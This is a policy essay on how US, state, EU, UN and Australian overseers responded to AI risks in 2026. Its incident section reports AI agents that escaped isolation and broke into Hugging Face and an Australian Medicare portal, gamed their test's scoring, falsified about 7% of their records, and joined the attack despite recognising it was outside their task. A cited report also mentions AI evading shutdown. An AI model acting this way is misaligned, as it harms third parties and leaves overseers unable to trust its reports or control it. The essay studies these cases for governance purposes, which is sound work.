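Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By early the next morning they had 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, with two races undecided, according to AP figures in Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). In the House they led by 228 to 139, with 68 races uncalled. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) also cites coverage by Reuters, ABC, CBS and Fox, among others, for its results. The new Congress meets in January.

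Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and demand documents about the secret review framework or CAISI's unpublished reports. They do not need the president's agreement, so scrutiny of the executive branch may improve well before the law does.

Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Even if Democrats win the last two Senate races, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," Trump said after the election, though he added that he was open to good ideas.

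Congress already has some drafts to work from. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing. Bills that do not pass expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January. If the new Congress took as long as the EU did to agree on its AI Act and bring it into force, a federal law would arrive in 2030.

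Congress could pass a shorter bill more quickly. Axios notes that Congress has never defined what counts as an AI incident, how developers should report one, or who should investigate. A law covering only those points would not need to specify how to test a model, and a company could comply with it without delaying a release.

### What the states require

California nearly enacted a much stricter law in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let a state agency update the definition of a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.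 He objected that it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, exactly a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 does not require outside audits or prohibit dangerous releases. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is little for companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

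California's SB 53 covers internal deployment. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless the two agree on another reasonable schedule. This gives California regular information about a stage that the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out. But the developers write the summaries themselves, and their models can improve a lot between reports.

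New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A short reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. Axios reports that state laws do not capture what happened at Hugging Face. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may explain why. It counts losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, and an agent can break into another company without hurting anyone. The definition also includes models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawmakers wrote these limits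 to avoid many trivial reports, but as a result developers may not have to report the failures that would best warn regulators of a worse one.

From 2027, California's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. SB 1047 would have let an agency do so. The table compares the state laws with the federal measures.

| Measure | Set-up time | Review time | Revision time | Power to hold back |
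|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting rule | Unfinished after almost 15 months | None; reports every quarter under the proposed rule | None before repeal | None |
| CAISI's agreements | About 9 months from the institute's creation to the first two | No published limit | By agreement with each company | None |
| June 2026 review framework | 60 days from order to framework | Up to 30 days | No published schedule | None |
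| June 2026 export controls | Existing law; letter sent 3 days after release | 18 days to lift them fully | Eased within 14 days | Barred foreign users, which in practice stopped all use |
| September accord | Promises took effect without a law | Left to companies and their auditors | Left to the companies | None |
| California's SB 53 | About 12 months; 23 from the introduction of SB 1047 | None; incident reports within 15 days | Yearly recommendations from 2027, then a new law | None |
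| New York's RAISE Act | About 22 months | None; incident reports within 72 hours | Changes to the statute need a new law | None |

### The case for federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Supporters of pre-emption for AI argue that developers sell the same model across the country and should not have to follow different rules in each state. Deadlines for reporting incidents already differ between California and New York, as do the offices that receive the reports. National security is also a federal responsibility, and state officials have no access to the NSA's classified test.

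Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers still had to comply with the state laws.

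A single national rule would be better than slightly different state rules if it required at least as much. As of late 2026, though, the federal alternative was a secret, voluntary framework and an unenforceable accord. Overriding the state laws at that point would have removed developers' legal duty to report on the models they use internally. Under SB 53, California can avoid duplication more cautiously by letting developers report incidents under a federal standard instead, if that standard is at least as strict.

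## International reports, panels and summits

Even a strict American law would not bind a developer in China, and most governments have neither a frontier developer to regulate nor a laboratory that can test a model. International bodies try to help by assessing AI's risks for many countries and giving governments a place to negotiate. They rely on persuasion because none of them can make a developer hand over a model or hold back a release.

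### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit and asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. The first edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal.

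More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and staff from AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to outside specialists, then a combined draft to senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers considered the comments but had full discretion over the text, so no government could veto a finding.

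The report lists China, but not the United States, among the countries with a nominee on the panel. American companies did take part as industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They could correct mistakes about their own models, but they could also argue for gentler wording.

The report does not recommend policies, which probably makes it easier for so many governments to support. Ministers who want advice on what to do next need another source.

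### Why a yearly report was too slow

Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a year before it appeared. By October the writers had decided that readers could not wait that long, so they published a shorter "Key Update" nine months after the first edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) gave several reasons in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, including the best models' progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields. These models answered about 5% of the questions correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October.

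Between January and August, the 50% time horizon of the best models also rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours, doubling every 4.4 months or faster.

The updates address only part of the mismatch with policy cycles that the 2026 edition describes. They give lawmakers newer figures but do not shorten the time a parliament needs to pass a law.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second International AI Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. A narrower report should be easier to keep current, and a new UN panel could take on the broader subjects.

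### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI. According to Onmanorama (2026), governments then negotiated the details, and the General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, about 11 months after the Compact's adoption. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about 21 months after the adoption.

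Some of that time was spent deciding who would sit on the panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts, to combine political support with scientific credibility. The General Assembly instead appointed 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, including two from the United States and two from China. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

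The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence on AI outside the military domain, and its findings do not need UN approval. Its reports may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, and the panel has no authority over developers. In its preliminary report (2026), the panel notes that even government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

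The panel is most useful to countries without their own testers. Its report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It also describes dangers that a British or American laboratory might overlook. For example, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and safeguards may not detect an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language.

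UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to UN News (2026). Governments had their first chance to discuss the report within a week, at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The second Dialogue is scheduled for May 2027 in New York, when the panel's next annual report will be ready, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

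Days after the Geneva meeting ended, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The preliminary report had described AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings", and this was a serious case outside the laboratory. Governments relying on the Dialogue alone would have waited ten months to discuss the attack.

The panel can also publish thematic briefs between annual reports, and it released its first on 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio identifies three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel found that stopping this attack gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents. Ten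 weeks is quick for a UN body, and the panel managed it partly by issuing the text before editing it. The brief and the preliminary report seem to be its only major publications up to early December 2026.

### What the summits promised and who checked

The Bletchley summit led to further summits in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026. The gap between summits grew from six months to nine and then twelve, while AI models were improving faster.

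The summits' agreements were voluntary, and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. British MPs checked one Bletchley promise, early access for AISI, and found that companies had not fully kept it. Leading companies made frontier safety commitments at Seoul, and the closest thing to a later check is a count by Bengio and colleagues, who found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025.

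That count doesn't show whether companies followed the documents they wrote. OpenAI missed its promised yearly review, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month as the India summit. The frameworks would be more useful if each summit began with an independent body's report on which earlier promises the companies had kept.

Governments' interest in safety also faded for a while. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, had earlier persuaded AI companies to report on how they followed a voluntary code of conduct. But G7 leaders hardly discussed frontier safety when they met in June 2025, according to *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025). Their statement on AI was mostly about growth and competitiveness.

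Some practical work continues between summits. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU set up a network of their AI testing institutes to compare methods. Members include the United States and Britain, but not China. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network replaced "safety" in its name with measurement and evaluation in late 2025. The network could still be among the more useful results of international cooperation, because a tester can adopt a better method without waiting for a summit.

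Safety was prominent again at the special summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). By its close, the summit had formally called only for countries to "begin discussions". dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* also reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security. He said companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets, which would create a penalty for refusing that most summit promises lack.

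### The British plan for the G20

Britain will lead the G20 in 2027. Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he would put AI at the centre of that year and seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to Kauno diena's *Andy Burnhamas*. On 30 November, a day after AISI sent him its warning, he told MPs that he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four guardrails for the agreement:

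- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to The Straits Times, Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. Signing the principles would not end the delay, because each country would still have to put them into practice.

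AISI is supposed to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Agreement on such proposals is usually slow. An existing international standard on managing AI risks took four to five years, which an industry representative quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) considered far too long.

The United States is the largest political obstacle. It did not join the G20 leaders' 2025 declaration, which covered AI, although the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* attributes this partly to concerns about South Africa, the host. President Trump has since dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico analysis, says that few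 people know what form the compact will take and that Burnham will probably avoid any big move in Miami. One source suggested starting with a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could agree sooner, but without the United States and China it would leave out the countries where companies develop almost all the leading models.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have also started separate talks with each other. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI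 tensions* (2026).

The two governments also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen around 18 November, was meant to advance the dialogue. The results of that meeting are not publicly clear.

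The dialogue is much narrower than a treaty, and each side still decides what to tell the other. But both governments can put real pressure on their own developers, which the UN panel cannot do. The June suspension showed how quickly the US government can act on a warning. An alert from the Chinese government about a dangerous model could be more useful than a long report, if it arrived in time and US officials believed it.

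| Body or agreement | Set-up time | Review time | Revision time | Power to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | About 14 months from Bletchley to the first edition | About a year per edition | 13 months between editions, when the scope changed; first update after 9 | None |
| UN scientific panel | About 11 months to create; 21 to the first report | Annual reports; about 10 weeks for the first brief | No published schedule for changing the mandate | None |
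| AI summits | First met in November 2023 | No regular check of promises | 6 to 12 months between summits | None |
| G20 compact | About 14 months planned, from announcement to signature | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Depends on each country's law |
| US and China dialogue | About 8 weeks from agreement to the Shenzhen meeting | No published period for alerts | By agreement | None of its own |

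### Whether shared evidence has to come first

Supporters of the reports argue that countries cannot agree on binding rules while they disagree about the facts. The think tank Chatham House says that agreements need a shared basic assessment of risk, and that enforcement becomes impossible if countries constantly dispute who is complying. The UN panel offers a start toward such an assessment, since its American and Chinese members broadly agree with its findings, although no member has to endorse every point.

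Chatham House also makes much of the case against relying on such bodies. It argues that the UN is too slow and lacks the technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that the need for consensus can reduce an agreement to whatever the most reluctant country will accept. By the time 40 experts or 30 governments have commented on a description of the most advanced AI systems, companies have usually released better ones.

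A consensus report is a poor place to set a capability threshold, because benchmark scores go out of date within months. Its more general findings last longer. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that testing models before release had become less reliable, and nothing since has made that warning obsolete. Governments could have based rules about outside access or incident reporting on that warning.

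Chatham House says that the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies, and that China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential model weights. A faster report would not change either position, which suggests that late evidence is not the main obstacle to international cooperation. Chatham House expects that lasting cooperation may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than coordinating.

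The alert channel suggests that smaller agreements can come sooner. The United States and China agreed to it about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, without first settling how dangerous AI would become. Limits on training would be much harder, because each country would need evidence that the other was obeying them.

Bengio chairs both expert bodies but has not waited for them to agree on policy. In October he joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They wanted developers to adopt strict containment immediately while governments worked on formal oversight. The G20 could take a similar approach by agreeing on incident reporting early in 2027 and leaving the harder parts of the compact for Manchester.

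## How overseers responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI models that companies were testing or using internally reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic's entered three organisations' systems in tests going back to April, and Google had an incident in May. In June, an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These cases were similar and happened within a few months, so response times can be compared more directly than they can for drugs or aircraft.

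| Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure | Independent report | First official inquiry | Formal proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 26 August | US House request, with logs due by 24 August | EU case reportedly planned for December or January |
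| Anthropic and three organisations, from April | By 30 July | To the European Commission, before 30 July | 30 July | Unclear | EU questions in October or November | EU case reportedly planned for December or January |
| Google, May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
| OpenAI and Medicare, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | None; the government withheld its own review | Government review, by 24 September | None; bill planned for 2027 |

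Press coverage of the official inquiries gives no timeline for Google's case. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, mentioned Google DeepMind and Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic in an address to the EU's expert panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico.

### How long developers took to notice

OpenAI had early warnings of the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an investigation the next day, repaired the affected service and let the tests resume. However, the people leading the response did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was.

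The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The blogger Dubach writes that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The company announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access.

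OpenAI already had software that scans the reasoning its models write out as they work. The company used it on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what the agents did. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

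The Medicare breach took much longer to find. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI has said it learned of the Australian breaches while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Australian agency might never have discovered the breach by itself. By then OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

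Live monitoring seems to help companies report incidents much sooner. After introducing it, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It had taken 84 days to tell the federal government about the Medicare incident. This is only one case, though, and Kwon was describing his own company's improvement.

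Existing laws do little to shorten this first delay. California's and New York's incident-reporting deadlines don't require a company to look for incidents, and a company that never looks may have nothing to report. California's quarterly risk summaries can't include breaches that developers haven't found. The White House accord promises monitoring during training, but it came after these incidents and is unenforceable. The EU's duty to assess and reduce risks comes closest to requiring better monitoring, if it covers models that are still in testing.

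### How long they took to tell anyone

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, then told Hugging Face and the public the next day. It had much less reason to wait than in the Medicare case, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit.

In the Medicare case, the time from the breach to the parliamentary hearing divides as follows:

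- 18 June to 12 August, from access to OpenAI's internal record: 55 days
- 12 August to 10 September, from the record to the email telling the government: 29 days
- 10 September to 6 October, from the email to the hearing: 26 days

The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and the hearing took place 110 days after the breach. Both totals are a day shorter if all the dates are Australian, because it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in. OpenAI may have found the breach before 12 August, in which case it found it sooner but waited longer to report it.

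Kwon apologised for the delay at the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to give partial information. Very early reports will include more false alarms and leave the recipient with more to check, but a month's delay is hard to justify when the agency could have taken the portal offline while OpenAI was still investigating.

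OpenAI also emailed the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first read it about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. It rated the incident's impact "low". A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September said the breach had no regulatory implications. The offices of the Prime Minister and several other ministers heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. The government therefore added to the delay, but much less than OpenAI did.

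A legal deadline could have shortened the wait for OpenAI's email. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and covered this incident, and the 72 hours had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August. California's 15-day limit, counted from the same date, would have ended on 27 August, but the state's narrow definition of a critical incident probably excludes this one. Under both laws, developers report to a state office, so neither law guarantees that a foreign government learns of a breach of its own systems.

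Australia had no such rule either. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify.

The European Commission heard much sooner about some other incidents. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before making their incidents public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The EU already required developers to report serious incidents, although the Commission could not enforce this until August. This suggests that a legal duty to report and a known office to call speed up disclosure. But Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and lacked an overall picture, partly because companies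 do not always know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

### What the outside investigators could examine

The first detailed outside account of the Hugging Face attack came from the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company's disclosure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, then published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

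Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to focus mainly on how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. About 7% of the records the investigators reviewed contained entries that agents had falsified. The experiments were small, but they are a serious warning for overseers, who need reliable records to work out what happened.

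The investigation covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. It left out the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the strength of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators also could not run the internal model that did most of the damage. They therefore learned a lot about how the agents behaved during one week of July, but much less about what the company should have done differently.

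Six days was also short for the amount of material. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues admit they could not rule out deliberately misleading analysis. They found no specific case of it, but the model made ordinary mistakes that they missed for some time.

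The original plan was a single two-day visit. At that point the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a much more complete set. As a result, they significantly expanded and revised their report, which would have been noticeably worse if published in early August.

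OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. However, they say that their concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in editing. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

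METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident's causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts. This seems sensible, provided somebody does the full investigation afterwards.

### Questions from Congress

Members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI to provide its internal incident logs by 24 August. OpenAI supplied some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the information.

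Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 9 September, 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure. He sent 16 questions and requested answers by 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he argued that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and recklessly let the tests continue. His inquiry was useful because METR and Redwood had not examined when the company knew. OpenAI's own timeline partly supports him, since staff saw warning signs in May, but according to OpenAI, the people who restarted the tests did not understand what those signs meant. The logs would help establish how much senior staff knew.

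Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks. OpenAI responded to him and another senator by pointing to its published report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

No findings from Hawley's inquiry seem to be public, and he will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. A new chair could continue the work, but companies do not have to answer a letter, so the inquiry's speed depends on OpenAI's cooperation unless Congress issues a subpoena. The state reporting laws would not have made Congress act faster, because they set deadlines for developers rather than legislators.

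### The Commission's questions and the dispute over its powers

The European Commission knew about the Hugging Face incident in July and sent developers general requests for information in August. Its specific questions about the incidents came later. Bloomberg and Punto Informatico date them to October, while Virkkunen said that specific questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. There may have been two rounds. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that replies arrived on 24 November.

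Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies and had announced no decision by early December. If it opens a case in mid-December, almost five months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would more than double in that period.

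Part of the difficulty is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing. A Commission official says the exemption stops applying once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, but some lawyers disagree.

The official's interpretation makes liability depend on where an escaped agent goes. Under it, the same lapse in containment could break EU law if the agent reached a European company, but not if it reached only an Australian website. The alternative argument, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, avoids this problem because the breach would lie in how they prepared for the test. KultureGeek points to Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from developing them. The Commission could use that duty to demand better containment before another agent escapes, though a developer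 might argue that the duty covers only the models it sells.

That distinction matters in the Hugging Face incident. Hawley's letter says that the internal research model was involved in 95% of the attack activity, and OpenAI never intended to release that model. The commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The Commission might have an easier case over Sol if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe, but that case would cover only a small part of what happened.

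The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It will need those facts to defend a broad reading of the law in court, so some of the delay is reasonable. But it could have asked most of these questions in August, when it gained the power to demand answers. A fixed period for following up serious incidents might have prevented the delay, but stricter reporting duties for companies would not have, because the Commission already knew about the attack.

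A case could also worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The possible fines are large enough to give the companies good reason to fight the Commission's interpretation, so settling whether the Act covers escaped test models could take much longer than the investigation.

### Australia's new rules

Australia moved quickly once its ministers knew about the Medicare breach. By 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email, the government had ordered a rapid review of its AI governance arrangements, according to The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026). On 10 November, 61 days after the email, it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It kept the review secret, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested this was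 for national security reasons.

The government plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development, allow independent checks of their models and report incidents quickly. These duties would address two of the delays in the Medicare case, because security controls could help a company find a breach sooner and a reporting deadline could make it tell the government sooner.

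Much of this is still only a plan. Under the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government would only "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. Albanese was firmer in public, saying that the protections would be part of a bill in 2027. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the length of the reporting period was not yet clear, but companies that reported promptly could expect some protection from penalties. That protection could matter as much as the deadline, because without it, a company that searches its old records carefully may mainly expose itself to fines.

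The review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent models they developed from causing harm. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants AI company leaders to be criminally liable because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such rich companies enough. A criminal case would also take time, and somebody would have to start it. The Australian Federal Police told Parliament that it had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

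Under the plan, Australia's AI Safety Institute would assess models independently. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to do this. Officials will also need to involve the institute sooner. Services Australia had not contacted it about the Medicare breach by the afternoon of 19 September, when one of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had.

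## Proposals to slow development, speed up review or rely on other checks

Australia's planned rules would make companies find and report incidents sooner, but models would keep improving while officials reviewed the reports. Some researchers and executives therefore want to slow AI development. Others would rather speed up review, hand it to a specialist body outside government, or leave AI to the courts and the market.

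### Slowing development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

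The argument for building those tools early is that they will take time to develop. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi warns that without this groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods. The main obstacle is the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every company might be safer if all slowed down, but each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do.

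Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow down now, both because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because of what the Hugging Face attack had shown. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

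Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study such behavior. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In Collingridge's terms, a slowdown is most useful once people can see the harms but can still change the technology.

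His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes five principles for legislation. One is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that still allows safety and security research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

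Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to develop and doubles the time horizon once. A wait of W days, with all work on the next generation stopped, would then increase the doubling time from 120 days to 120 + W days.

| Wait | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 64 times |
| 14 days | About 4.5 months | About 41 times |
| 60 days | 6 months | 16 times |
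| 90 days | 7 months | 11 times |

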